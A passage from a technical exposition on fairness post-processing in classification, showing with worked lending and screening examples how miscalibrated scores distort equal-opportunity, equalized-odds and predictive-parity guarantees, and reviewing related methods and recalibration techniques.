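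Even good BISG probabilities may not be calibrated on the joint levels that LinearPost needs. Two people on the same block with the same surname get the same probability, whatever their credit scores. If the members of one group on that block tend to have higher credit scores, BISG understates the group's share among those who get loans, as the constant predictor does in the example. This error can occur even when totals for the whole population are accurate, as they were in the Florida test. A lender can check for it only by comparing predicted and actual group shares at each level of its credit score, which requires a sample of applicants whose group it knows.

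## Equal opportunity and equalized odds: when scores stand in for outcomes

To check equal opportunity, a lender must know how many good borrowers it approved and how many it rejected. It can count them among past applicants whose outcomes it knows, or estimate the counts using scores in place of outcomes. If the scores are not calibrated within each group, the estimated true positive rates can be equal across groups even when the actual rates differ widely.

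### Counted and computed rates

Let dᵢ be 1 if person i gets a loan and 0 otherwise, or the chance of a loan if there is a lottery. With known outcomes Yᵢ, the lender can count group g's true positive rate:

T_g = Σ Yᵢdᵢ / Σ Yᵢ.

Without outcomes, it can compute a substitute from the scores, which is the share of the group's expected positives who get loans:

C_g = Σ Sᵢdᵢ / Σ Sᵢ.

Suppose the lender approves the top two levels in group A, where the scores are correct. Both formulas give 420/500, or 84 per cent. In group B, the model is overconfident and gives the three levels scores of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. Added up over all the applicants in group B, these scores total 320, although 380 people will repay.

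The plug-in method now chooses a rule in B with a computed rate of 84 per cent, so the scores of the approved people must add up to 0.84 × 320 = 269. The top level contributes 190, and 79 per cent of the middle level, chosen by lottery, contributes 79. But only 160 people at the top level repay, so the loans reach 239 of B's 380 good borrowers, or 63 per cent. To match A, the lender would have to approve everyone in B's top two levels and about 49 per cent of the lowest. That is 696 loans in B, nearly twice the 358 made under the plug-in rule.

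### How far apart the two rates can be

Let m(s) be the real outcome rate among people in group g with score s, and let b_g be the group's base rate. The calibration error in this section is the average distance between the two within the group:

ε_g = E[|S − m(S)|, among members of g].

If decisions depend only on the score and the group, then b_g × T_g = E[m(S) × d] and C_g × E[S] = E[S × d], with all averages taken within the group. Combining these gives

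C_g − T_g = E[(S − m(S)) × (d − C_g)] / b_g.

Both d and C_g lie between 0 and 1, so the difference is at most ε_g/b_g. If a method makes the computed rates of two groups equal, the real gap is therefore at most

ε_A/b_A + ε_B/b_B.

In the example, ε_A is 0 and ε_B is 0.12, so the bound is 0.12/0.38, or 32 percentage points. The actual gap is 21 points. The equation also shows that 20 of the 21 points come from the 600 people at B's lowest level, none of whom get loans. The model predicts that 30 of them will repay, but 120 do. A calibration check limited to people near or above the threshold would miss the miscalibration that causes nearly all of the gap.

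Dividing by the base rate makes small calibration errors serious when positive outcomes are rare. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people in a screening programme have a disease. The model gives 500 people a score of 0.2, which is correct, and the programme refers them for tests. Everyone else gets a score of 0.001, although about 1 per cent of them are ill. The average calibration error is only 0.009, but the true positive rate computed from the scores is 91 per cent, while the real rate is 50 per cent. This is because the scores of the people not referred add up to only about 10 cases, when 100 of them are ill.

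False positive rates follow the same equation with 1 − S in place of S and 1 − b_g in place of b_g. In the screening example, the computed and real false positive rates differ by less than 0.1 points. When outcomes are rare, a plug-in method for equalized odds can therefore get false positive rates almost exactly right but true positive rates badly wrong.

Some errors in the scores leave the computed rate correct. If every score in a group is half the true probability, for example, the factor of one half cancels from the ratio. An error that is the same in both groups may partly cancel when the lender compares them. If A's scores are overconfident in the same way as B's, and the lender again approves A's top two levels and matches the computed rate in B, the real rates are 84 and 87 per cent. If it approves only A's top level, they are 64 and 56 per cent.

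### Thresholds from group ROC curves

Hardt and colleagues avoid the problem by using scores only to rank people. Their method takes a sample with known outcomes and computes each group's false positive rate and true positive rate at every threshold. These pairs of rates form the group's ROC curve.

Choosing at random between two thresholds can give any point on the straight line between their points on the ROC curve. Mixing in decisions that ignore the score gives points below the curve. Each group can therefore reach any point between the diagonal and the upper convex hull of its ROC curve.

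Equal opportunity requires every group to be at the same height on this plot, while equalized odds requires them all to be at the same point, which must lie in the area that every group can reach. The method also calculates the loss from the counts and picks the qualifying point where it is lowest. For equalized odds, finding that point means solving a small linear program.

If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the best common point in the example has a false positive rate of 22.6 per cent and a true positive rate of 68.4 per cent, the same rates as in the first section. Accuracy at that point is 73.5 per cent, compared with 74 per cent without a constraint.

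If B's scores become 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, each level still contains the same people and the same number of them repay, so the ROC curve stays the same and the method picks the same rule. An error that preserves the order of scores within each group therefore doesn't reduce this method's parity or accuracy.

The method also works without a score. Hardt and colleagues show how to start from a yes-or-no prediction and flip some predictions at random, with a probability set separately for each combination of group and prediction. If the lender knows only whether each applicant is in the top two levels, the best rule with equalized odds is 70 per cent accurate. The score's finer detail therefore adds about 3 percentage points of accuracy here.

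Ranking errors do reduce accuracy. With the group-calibrated scores that give 300 self-employed people in B the same score of 0.4, the ROC method still achieves equalized odds, but its accuracy is only 66 per cent. The method works better with a miscalibrated score that ranks people well than with a calibrated one that ranks them badly.

Hardt and colleagues ignore sampling error by assuming that the lender knows the joint distribution of score, group and outcome. In practice the lender has a finite sample. If the real true positive rate is 84 per cent, an estimate from 100 people with positive outcomes has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and an estimate from 1,000 has one of 1.2 points. The sample must also be separate from the model's training data, because a network that has memorized who repaid would appear to have a true positive rate near 100 per cent in every group.

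### Setting thresholds without outcomes

Outcomes are often scarce, while features and group membership are available for many more people. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, propose a plug-in method for equal opportunity that uses both kinds of data. It has three steps:

1. Train a model of the outcome on the data with outcomes.
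2. On the data without outcomes, estimate the share of people who are in each group and have a positive outcome, by multiplying the group's average score by its share of the population.
3. Apply the equal opportunity thresholds for equal costs, and search for the multiplier that makes the computed rates C_A and C_B as close as possible.

Chzhen and colleagues prove that the real gap shrinks to zero as both datasets grow. The main assumption is that, within each group, the average distance between the scores and the true probabilities also shrinks to zero. They call this assumption rather weak, because statisticians have proved it for many kinds of model under suitable conditions. Their examples include logistic regression, nearest neighbours and some random forests, but not neural networks.

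The theorem gives no rate at which the gap shrinks, because that depends on how quickly the model learns. Extra data without outcomes improves only the second and third steps. If B's scores stay at 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, the lender would still compute a rate of 84 per cent when the actual rate is 63 per cent, even with data on millions more applicants without outcomes.

In experiments on five datasets, the method combined with random forests left gaps of 2 to 4 points in true positive rates, compared with 5 to 9 points for the method of Hardt and colleagues, and it was at least as accurate on every dataset. In a separate test on census data, where only a tenth of the records had outcomes, adding records without outcomes reduced the gap from 6 points to 4.

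This is weak evidence against the argument for counting, because some of the datasets are small. The German credit data has 1,000 people, with 300 in each test set. If each group had 100 positive outcomes in the test set and a true positive rate between 80 and 90 per cent, even a perfectly fair rule would show an average gap of 3 to 5 percentage points by chance.

On the larger Adult census dataset, with about 49,000 people, one type of logistic regression still had a gap of 12 points after the method of Hardt and colleagues was applied. That is far more than sampling error should produce. The cause may be how this comparison method was fitted, for example if the thresholds were chosen on the model's own training data.

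### More than two outcomes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, developed OptFair for problems with several possible outcomes and unknown group membership. Its post-processing version needs one model that predicts the outcome and another that predicts the group from the features and the outcome. For each possible decision y, it computes β_y(x), the estimated probability that y is correct, adjusted by multipliers for fairness. It then picks y with probability proportional to exp(β_y(x)/τ). A small τ makes the decision nearly deterministic.

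Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a large enough sample, the real gap exceeds the permitted one by at most a constant times

ε₁ + ε₂/τ + Ω.

The first term, ε₁, is the average distance between the two models' outputs and the true probabilities. The second depends on the size of the sample used to fit the multipliers, and the third reflects the error in the counted frequencies of groups and outcomes. A larger sample shrinks the last two terms but not ε₁, so the permitted gap is a reliable limit only if the models are accurate. LinearPost's general bound has the same weakness for these criteria.

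OptFair uses outcomes in one more place than the method of Chzhen and colleagues. It counts the people with each combination of group and outcome, but it still relies on the models to estimate how many of them get the right decision. For a group's true positive rate, it therefore counts the denominator but uses the models to estimate the numerator.

This mixture can reverse the direction of the error. In the example, the lender now knows that 380 people in B repay, and approves people until their scores add up to 0.84 × 380 = 319. The scores in the top two levels add up to 290, so the lender has to approve 97 per cent of the lowest level to get the other 29. The real true positive rate is then 99 per cent.

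| How the method measures B's rate | Approved in B | Measured rate | Real rate | Real rate in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Top level, 79% of middle | 84% | 63% | 84% |
| Scores for numerator, count for denominator | Top two levels, 97% of lowest | 84% | 99% | 84% |
| Counts only | Top two levels, 49% of lowest | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues tested OptFair on three tabular datasets and one set of face photographs, using neural networks for three of the four. They report a better balance between accuracy and fairness than earlier methods, including LinearPost. Good average results are compatible with the theorem because they depend on how accurate the models were on these datasets.

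### Using outcomes only for the last step

A method can also use estimated probabilities to determine the form of its decision rule and outcomes to choose the rule's final settings. *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2024) describes a method that starts from the most accurate decisions and reverses some of them. Each person's bias score is the estimated change in the fairness gap if their decision is reversed, divided by the estimated loss of accuracy. For equal opportunity, the method reverses decisions whose bias score passes a cutoff. For equalized odds, it gives each person two bias scores and uses a straight line to separate the decisions it reverses from those it keeps.

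Miscalibrated scores distort this comparison. For someone at B's lowest level, the correct score of 0.2 gives approval a bias score of (0.2/0.19)/0.6, or about 1.75 in absolute value. A miscalibrated score of 0.05 gives (0.05/0.19)/0.9, or about 0.29, so the method underestimates the size of the bias score by a factor of six.

But Chen and colleagues choose the cutoff or line on validation data with known outcomes. They keep only the rules whose gap on that data is within the limit and pick the most accurate of these. Distorted bias scores may lead to a less accurate rule, but they don't distort the measured gap, because it is counted from the known outcomes.

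### What the large comparison tested

Simple group thresholds succeeded in the large study by Cruz and Hardt. Their method measures error rates from labels, so the study supports label-based methods in particular rather than post-processing in general.

The study combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods that act before or during training. Including the four unmodified models, there were 20 combinations, and the study trained 50 versions of each on every dataset. The data was split 60/20/20 into training, test and validation sets. In the five main census tasks, the protected attribute was race, with four groups.

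A fairness-trained model is hard to compare with an ordinary one because it is usually fairer but less accurate. Cruz and Hardt solve this by "unprocessing" the fair model. They take its scores and choose the group thresholds that maximize accuracy on the validation data, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the underlying scores are. They then take the model with the highest accuracy after this step and post-process it to every level of fairness.

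For approximate equalized odds, they solve a linear program whose variables are one pair of error rates (FPR_g, TPR_g) per group. It minimizes the expected loss subject to two conditions:

- each pair lies within the area that the group's ROC curve allows;
- no two groups differ by more than r in either rate.

Allowing a small gap can restore lost accuracy. In the example population, a gap of 1.1 points brings accuracy back to the full 74 per cent. In group A, the lender approves everyone at 0.8 and about 27 per cent of those at 0.5. In group B, it approves everyone at the top two score levels.

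On the main income task, the most accurate classifier had a 38-point gap between racial groups in one of the two error rates. When Cruz and Hardt included only Black and white people, the gap was 16 points.

In three of the five main tasks, the best scores came from a model that had used a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that such methods sometimes help by producing more accurate scores, and note that some also use much more computing time.

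The validation sets for these five tasks had roughly 120,000 to 460,000 people with known outcomes, so sampling error was small. The study did not include plug-in post-processing methods. The study's success required scores that rank people well within each group, but the scores did not have to be correct as probabilities.

### A direct comparison

Jiang and Dobriban (2025) compare the two approaches more directly in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*. Their own method also uses counted error rates. It finds each group's ROC curve on data with outcomes, chooses a target pair of error rates for each group, and builds a randomized rule that reaches the targets while changing few decisions. The method can impose several fairness criteria at once.

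Jiang and Dobriban compared it with LinearPost on 50 random splits of the COMPAS data and of census income data, using scores from a small neural network. LinearPost fits its rule without outcomes, but the data included them, so Jiang and Dobriban could measure the true positive rates on the same people used to fit the rule.

| Data and groups | Gap in true positive rates, equalized odds with a limit of 5 points | Gap in true positive rates, equal opportunity with a limit of 10 points |
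|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, two racial groups | 9 points | 13 points |
| Census income, by gender | 3 points | 9 points |
| Census income, five racial groups | 6 points | 11 points |

On COMPAS, LinearPost exceeded both limits even on the data used to fit it. The rates computed from the scores must have been within the limits, so the scores did not match the outcomes. On the census data, the gaps were within the limits or about 1 point above them. The size of the training sets may explain the difference, since the network learned from about 1,600 defendants in COMPAS and about 500,000 people in the census data.

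Jiang and Dobriban do not examine whether miscalibration caused the excess. Chance may account for part of it, since all 50 splits came from the same 5,278 defendants, but the pattern is what the bound predicts.

Their own method kept the gap in true positive rates on COMPAS to about 3 points, on both the fitting data and new data. Its accuracy was 61 per cent, against 67 per cent for LinearPost. This difference does not show how much accuracy is lost by counting outcomes, because their method also had to satisfy demographic parity and equal positive predictive values.

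### What outcome data costs

Label-based methods need enough positive outcomes in every group. To estimate a true positive rate of 84 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 point, a lender needs about 1,340 people who repaid. That requires about 3,500 people with known outcomes at B's base rate of 38 per cent, and about 67,000 at a base rate of 2 per cent.

A rare outcome therefore causes problems for both approaches, but even a small sample can reveal a large error. In the screening example, the computed rate was wrong by 41 percentage points. Following up 2,000 randomly chosen people would find about 40 with the disease, enough to estimate the real rate of 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

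Outcomes also take time to observe. The COMPAS data records whether people reoffended within two years, and a lender may wait longer to learn whether a loan is repaid. By then the applicant pool may have changed, and the old counts may no longer apply.

Missing outcomes are a harder problem. A lender usually learns whether someone repays only if it made the loan. Suppose it has always approved only the top two levels in both groups. Every known good borrower is then in those levels, so the true positive rate calculated from its records is 100 per cent in both A and B, while the real rates are 84 and 68 per cent. Plug-in methods have the same problem, because their models are trained on the same records and have to extrapolate the repayment rate at the lowest level.

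The lender could instead approve a small random sample of the people it would normally reject. At the lowest score level, about 80 of 100 such loans would default. This is expensive, but it would provide the missing outcomes for the people whose scores caused most of the error in the example.

### Trade-off curves from soft labels

The same substitution affects estimates of how much accuracy a classifier must give up to be fair. The soft-label method of Sharma and colleagues traces a curve of the lowest possible error rate at each level of fairness. At each point, it estimates the error rate by adding up the soft labels of rejected people and one minus the soft labels of accepted people, and it estimates the true positive rates with the formula for C_g. It then searches for the multiplier that gives the desired gap.

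These curves inherit the error on both axes. In the example with correct soft labels in A and overconfident ones in B, the method estimates that the lowest error rate a classifier could achieve with exact equal opportunity is 20 per cent, but the real minimum is 26 per cent. The rules that appear to achieve 20 per cent actually have an error rate of 26 per cent and a gap in true positive rates of 18 to 21 points.

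Sharma and colleagues intend the curve as a benchmark that no method can beat. Overconfident soft labels make it too optimistic, so developers may look for improvements that are not possible. Underconfident soft labels are worse because they make the curve too pessimistic, and a real classifier can then appear to beat it. If both groups had soft labels of 0.65, 0.5 and 0.35, the estimated minimum error would be 38 per cent, and a fair classifier with an error of 26 per cent would appear to fall below the minimum.

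The test with noisy soft labels on census data is less reassuring than it seems, because the curve would also stay below the results of every competing method if overconfident soft labels had pushed it too low. A better check would measure the error rate and the gap for a few of the rules behind the curve on a sample with known outcomes.

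## Predictive parity and methods that promise to preserve calibration

Applying a threshold to perfectly group-calibrated scores usually violates predictive parity, as the first section showed. Group calibration requires each score to correspond to the same outcome rate in every group, while predictive parity requires each decision to do so.

### Why a threshold breaks predictive parity

Canetti and colleagues start from the fact that, if scores are group-calibrated, the outcome rate among the people a rule selects equals their average score. With a threshold of 0.5 in the example, approved applicants average 0.70 in A, where two-thirds of them score 0.8, but 0.65 in B, where only half do. The averages can differ even though each score means the same thing in both groups, because calibration does not equalize the mix of scores above the threshold.

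Separate thresholds can equalize one of the two rates. Suppose the lender approves everyone in B who scores 0.8 but only half of those who score 0.5, chosen by lottery. Then 70 per cent of approved applicants repay in both groups, but 24 per cent of B's rejected applicants would have repaid, compared with 20 per cent of A's.

This correction also applies the stricter rule to B, the group with the lower base rate. Canetti and colleagues object that a disadvantaged group may have to meet a higher standard to achieve parity. On the COMPAS data, equalizing the outcome rate among those selected made the rule more permissive for white defendants.

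They also prove that group thresholds cannot always equalize both rates at once. In their counterexample, two groups have the same base rate, but one group has more scores near 0.5. That group's scores separate people less well, so every pair of thresholds leaves a gap between the groups in at least one rate.

One solution they offer is to leave some cases undecided and pass them to another process, such as a human reviewer. If the lender in the example defers everyone who scores 0.5, approves those at 0.8 and rejects those at 0.2, predictive parity holds exactly among the remaining 1,600 people.

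Deferral can also equalize the true and false positive rates. The lender defers 200 of A's applicants at 0.8 and 200 of B's at 0.2. The remaining 800 people in each group have the same mix of scores, so any single threshold treats the two groups identically. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates remains, because someone still has to decide the deferred cases, and the complete process cannot in general satisfy all the criteria.

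### Which outcome rates a group can reach

Benger and Ligett achieve predictive parity without deferring anyone. Let b be a group's base rate and q its selection rate. PPV is the outcome rate among the selected, and FOR is the outcome rate among the rejected. Every rule satisfies

b = q × PPV + (1 − q) × FOR.

For a fixed selection rate, a higher PPV means a lower FOR. PPV is highest when people are selected from the top score down, with a lottery among those tied at the last score if necessary.

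A rule that ignores the score and selects a random share q of the group has PPV = FOR = b. If the lender uses this random rule for some people and the top-down rule for the rest, PPV and FOR both move towards b in proportion. The lender can therefore achieve any pair of PPV and FOR on the straight line between the pairs that the two rules produce. Repeating this for every selection rate gives all the pairs achievable for the group.

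Predictive parity requires a pair of predictive values that every group can reach. Benger and Ligett prove that the rule with the lowest expected loss has its pair on the edge of the region that all groups can reach, and their algorithm finds the rule by tracing that edge. With many groups, this region may be empty.

In the example population, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best pair is a PPV of 74 per cent and a FOR of 26 per cent. The lender approves everyone at 0.8, half of A's applicants at 0.5 and a quarter of B's at 0.5. Accuracy is still 74 per cent, because a decision about someone at 0.5 is equally likely to be right whether the lender approves or rejects them.

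Sometimes a lottery at the threshold is not enough. If the lender wants a PPV of 70 per cent, the lowest FOR that B can reach is 24 per cent, while A's ordinary threshold rule gives 20 per cent. To match B, the lender has to make less accurate decisions in A. It could, for example, approve everyone in A who scores 0.8, 69 per cent of those who score 0.5 and 6 per cent of those who score 0.2. Some people who score 0.2 would then get loans while some who score 0.5 would not.

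### Parity by making one group worse off

When wrong approvals are 1.5 times as bad as wrong rejections, the best unconstrained rule approves only applicants who score 0.8. Approved applicants then repay at the same rate in both groups, but the FOR is 30 per cent in A and 27.5 per cent in B. The best rule under predictive parity raises B's FOR to 30 per cent by rejecting 40 of the 200 applicants in B who score 0.8, chosen by lottery.

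This rule has a value of 112 on the scale used earlier, compared with 120 without a constraint, 103 under equal opportunity and 100 under demographic parity. The lender loses little, but the rule makes B worse off without helping anyone in A. B's true positive rate falls from 42 to 34 per cent, while A's stays at 64.

Benger and Ligett tested their algorithm on two real scoring systems, FICO and COMPAS. The positive outcome is avoiding default for FICO, a US credit score, and reoffending for COMPAS. The FICO scores are group-calibrated by construction, because the score assigned to each group in a score band is that group's outcome rate in the band.

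| Data and rule | PPV, white | PPV, Black | FOR, white | FOR, Black | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, threshold of 0.5 | 91.0% | 78.5% | 19.8% | 12.9% | 88.2% |
| FICO, most accurate rule with parity | 91.2% | 91.2% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 86.8% |
| FICO, parity rule closest to equalized odds | 92.8% | 92.8% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 86.6% |
| COMPAS, threshold of 0.5 | 66.1% | 68.1% | 32.7% | 36.2% | 66.3% |
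| COMPAS, most accurate rule with parity | 64.5% | 64.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 65.6% |
| COMPAS, parity rule closest to equalized odds | 68.1% | 68.1% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 65.3% |

On the FICO data, the most accurate rule with parity raises both PPV and FOR in both groups. Each group's base rate is fixed, so this is possible only if the rule approves fewer people. The equation above implies that approvals of Black borrowers fall by at least 18 per cent, whatever their base rate. The rule is a plain threshold for Black borrowers but cannot be a threshold alone for white borrowers.

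The COMPAS figures are less certain. Benger and Ligett gave each COMPAS score the reoffending rate at that score for both groups combined, and treated the result as calibrated for each group. The rates in the table are therefore computed from scores, not counted separately among Black and white defendants.

### How calibration error breaks parity

Suppose no score differs from the real outcome rate at that score, within its group, by more than e. Benger and Ligett prove that their method then leaves a gap of at most 2e in PPV and at most 2e in FOR. The proof for PPV has four steps:

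1. The method computes each group's PPV as the average score of the people it selects, and makes these averages equal. Call the common value P.
2. Let m(s) be the real outcome rate at score s in a group. Decisions depend only on the score, the group and chance, so the people selected at score s also have an outcome rate of m(s). The real PPV is therefore the average of m(S) among the selected.
3. The real PPV minus P is the average of m(S) − S among the selected. Each of these differences lies between −e and e, so their average does too.
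4. Each group's real PPV is therefore within e of P, and two numbers within e of P are at most 2e apart.

The same argument for the rejected gives the bound on FOR.

In the example, suppose A's scores are correct and B's are overconfident, at 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. With equal costs, the method's targets are a PPV of 70 per cent and a FOR of 20 per cent. A meets both, but under the lottery described above, B's actual PPV is 63 per cent and its FOR is 30 per cent. The largest score error is 0.15, so the general bound on each gap is 30 percentage points. Because A's scores are correct, the argument here tightens that bound to 15 points. The actual gaps are 7 points in PPV and 10 in FOR.

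The error also harms B's strongest applicants. Overconfident scores make B's good and bad borrowers look easier to tell apart than they are, so the method adds more randomness to B's decisions to match A. It rejects 24 per cent of B's applicants at the top level and approves 8 per cent of those at the bottom. Accuracy across both groups falls from 74 to 71 per cent.

The bound uses the largest error rather than the average, which matters when a rule selects few people. If the average calibration error in a group is ε and the selection rate is q, the real PPV can differ from the computed one by up to ε/q. With an average error of 0.01 and a selection rate of 2 per cent, the difference can reach 50 percentage points. A low expected calibration error is therefore weak evidence of predictive parity when few people are selected.

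### Tests with approximate calibration

Benger and Ligett tested the bound on an artificial population of two equal groups, one with five score levels and the other with three. With correct scores, the most accurate rule with parity had a PPV of 80 per cent, a FOR of 31 per cent and an accuracy of 72.4 per cent. They then added random errors to the scores, with the largest error set to one of ten values from 0.01 to 0.10, and repeated this 100 times for each value.

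The resulting gaps were usually well below 2e, and accuracy stayed close to the optimum. But random errors partly cancel when the method averages over the selected people. An overconfident model's high scores are all off in the same direction, so its errors may cancel much less.

Benger and Ligett's test on census data is more realistic. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. Using predictions for people the model had not been trained on, they recalibrated it separately for men and women by sorting scores into 100 bins. They then applied the method to a test set without using its outcomes, and repeated the procedure over 100 random splits.

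| | Threshold of 0.5 on raw scores | Group recalibration and parity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in PPV | 3.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Average gap in FOR | 3.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Accuracy | 81.9% | 81.7% |

The method removed most of both gaps and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points. These gaps are averages over the lottery, so a single run would add some chance variation. The comparison also changes both the calibration and the decision rule, so it does not show how the rule would perform on the raw scores.

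Benger and Ligett then reduced the amount of calibration data while keeping 100 bins per group. The gaps grew, but with at least 10 per cent of the original data they usually stayed below 1 point, and accuracy stayed within 1 point of the unconstrained model. Both groups here are large, and a small minority group could have much noisier bins even in a dataset of the same size.

### Equalizing one cost by withholding information

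Pleiss and colleagues try to keep scores calibrated while making one kind of error equally costly across groups. They measure errors in the scores themselves, before anyone makes a decision:

- the false positive cost, F, is the average score of people with negative outcomes;
- the false negative cost, N, is the average shortfall from 1 among people with positive outcomes.

Both costs are zero for a perfect score. They are linked by an identity that holds for any score, calibrated or not. A group's average score is a weighted average over its two outcomes:

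E[S] = (1 − b) × E[S | Y = 0] + b × E[S | Y = 1].

The average score of people with positive outcomes is 1 − N, so

E[S] = (1 − b) × F + b × (1 − N).

Subtracting b from both sides gives

E[S] − b = (1 − b) × F − b × N.

A calibrated score has an average of b, so the left side is zero and N = F × (1 − b)/b. All calibrated scores for a group therefore lie on one straight line in a plot of N against F. Groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only where N and F are both zero, so equalizing both across groups requires perfect prediction.

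Equalizing one cost is sometimes possible. With the true probabilities as scores, F and N are both 0.356 in group A, while in B they are 0.287 and 0.468. To equalize N, the method has to make A's scores worse, since it assumes that nobody can improve B's. It picks a random share of people in A and replaces their scores with the base rate of 0.5. Replacing everyone's score would raise N to 0.5, so the required share is

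(0.468 − 0.356) / (0.5 − 0.356) = 78 per cent.

The new scores are still calibrated, because half of a random sample of A repays. But more than three-quarters of A's applicants lose their individual assessments, and nobody in B benefits. The gap in F also grows from 0.07 to 0.18.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that, if the original scores are the best available, no method that preserves calibration can do better than withholding information from people at random. They call this result unsettling in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. No solution exists if one group's weighted error is higher than the other group's would be if everyone in that other group received its base rate as a score.

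The experiments cover all these possibilities. On census income data, the method equalized N between men and women but widened the gap in F. On heart disease data, the weighted costs for middle-aged and older adults were already close, so the method had to change little. On COMPAS, the method could not equalize F between Black and white defendants, because that would have required making the white group's scores worse than assigning everyone in the group its base rate.

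### What a wrong group average does

If a group's average score is wrong by δ = E[S] − b, the identity gives

N = F × (1 − b)/b − δ/b.

The group's line shifts down by δ/b if the scores are too high on average, and up by δ/b if they are too low. B's overconfident scores average 0.32 instead of 0.38, so the line moves up by 0.06/0.38, or 0.16. At the actual F of 0.18, the line for calibrated scores gives an N of 0.29, but the actual N is 0.45.

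If group A's scores are correct and everyone's score in group B is wrong by the same amount, the method's result can change completely.

| B's scores | Average score in B | F in B | N in B | Share of A's scores to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.38 | 0.287 | 0.468 | 78% |
| 0.1 too high | 0.48 | 0.387 | 0.368 | 9% |
| 0.1 too low | 0.28 | 0.187 | 0.568 | No solution |

Repayment in B is equally predictable in every row. Raising all of B's scores lowers B's N and raises its F, so equality seems easy to reach. Lowering them pushes B's N above 0.5, the highest N that A can reach by withholding scores, so equality becomes impossible.

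The method can still equalize the measured cost in the second row because it calculates F and N from data with known outcomes. But B's scores remain miscalibrated, so the result no longer has both calibration and equal costs.

A score can also lie on the line without being calibrated. If A's scores are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, their average is still 0.5, and F and N are both 0.284. The score is exactly on A's line, even though its average calibration error is 0.12. Pleiss and colleagues plot these lines to show how well their models are calibrated, but the plot can show miscalibration only when a group's average score is wrong.

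They also prove that (1 − b) × F and b × N differ by at most twice the average calibration error. The identity gives a tighter limit, because the difference equals the error in the group's average score, which cannot exceed the average calibration error.

### The version in AIF360

Many developers know this method as "calibrated equalized odds", its name in the open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360. The toolkit's documentation describes it as a method for "calibrated classifier score outputs", and users can choose to equalize the false positive cost, the false negative cost or a weighted combination. The name is misleading because the method does not calibrate scores or achieve full equalized odds.

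In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) published standard information sheets for 24 fairness methods. Their sheet for version 0.6.1 of the AIF360 method says the classifier must be calibrated for each protected group. They label the method "No Fairness Guarantee" and report that it did not seem to improve fairness on the Adult census data.

One possible reason is that equal average costs do not give equal error rates once someone applies a threshold. After the correction in the example, 82 per cent of A has a score of exactly 0.5, including those who already had that score. A threshold of 0.5 approves 91 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B, while a threshold of 0.6 approves 9 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. The two groups have the same N in both cases, but a small change in the threshold reverses which group has the higher approval rate.

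### Trading one kind of unfairness for another

Elzayn and Goldin show how much a gap in one criterion must grow when a method closes another. Their January 2026 accounting identity, introduced earlier for scores, follows from splitting the covariance between group and outcome in two ways. Let G be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, and let S be calibrated over the whole population. Then

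Cov(Y, G) = E[Cov(Y, G | S)] + Cov(S, G),

Cov(S, G) = E[Cov(S, G | Y)] + Cov(E[S | Y], E[G | Y]).

E[Cov(Y, G | S)] measures miscalibration between groups, and E[Cov(S, G | Y)] measures gaps in average score between people with the same outcome. Let D be A's share of those who repay minus its share of those who default. For a yes-or-no outcome, Cov(Y, G) equals Var(Y) × D. The last covariance equals (Var(Y) − MSE) × D, where MSE is the score's mean squared error. Combining these equations gives

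miscalibration + gaps in average score = MSE × D.

Elzayn and Goldin also derive a version of the identity for decisions. They replace each decision with the outcome rate among everyone who receives it, giving a score with only two values. This score is calibrated over the whole population by construction, so the identity holds for any decision rule, even one based on badly miscalibrated scores. In this version, gaps in PPV and FOR replace miscalibration, and gaps in true and false positive rates replace gaps in average score.

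| Rule in the example, equal costs | From PPV and FOR gaps | From true and false positive rate gaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 0.0060 | 0.0170 | 0.0230 |
| Predictive parity | 0 | 0.0234 | 0.0234 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0237 | 0 | 0.0237 |

The two fairness methods barely change the total, but they move all of it into the criterion they do not enforce. The total depends on the squared error of the two-valued score, so it can rise even when accuracy does not. Here, predictive parity and the single threshold are both 74 per cent accurate.

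Elzayn and Goldin found a similar pattern when they tested the AIF360 version of calibrated equalized odds and eight other fairness methods on four standard datasets. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and they often lowered accuracy, which increased the total. As Elzayn and Goldin increased a logistic regression's penalty on gaps in average score, those gaps shrank but miscalibration between groups grew.

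The identity for scores, unlike the one for decisions, fails if the scores are not calibrated over the whole population. With scores of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 in both groups, the squared error is 0.196 and the identity gives a total unfairness of 0.024, but the actual total is 0.033. Elzayn and Goldin avoid this problem in their experiments by recalibrating every model first.

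## Recalibrating scores before the fairness step

Recalibration can correct miscalibrated scores without retraining the model. It fits a map f, using data from people with known outcomes, that replaces each score s with an estimate of the outcome rate among people who score s. The standard methods allow maps of different shapes, so they correct different distortions and need different amounts of data.

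### Four standard methods

Write L(s) = log(s/(1 − s)) for the log-odds of a score, and σ for the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. Platt scaling fits a slope α and an intercept β:

f(s) = σ(α × L(s) + β).

The developer picks the pair with the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration data. Temperature scaling has no intercept and fits a single divisor T:

f(s) = σ(L(s)/T).

Isotonic regression accepts any map that never decreases, and picks the one that minimizes

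Σ (f(sᵢ) − Yᵢ)².

The usual algorithm starts with the outcome rate at each score and merges neighbouring scores when the higher one has the lower rate. Suppose ten people score 0.6, ten score 0.7 and ten score 0.8, and 5, 8 and 6 of them repay, respectively. The repayment rate falls from 0.8 in the second group to 0.6 in the third, so the algorithm merges those two groups and gives all 20 people a score of 0.7.

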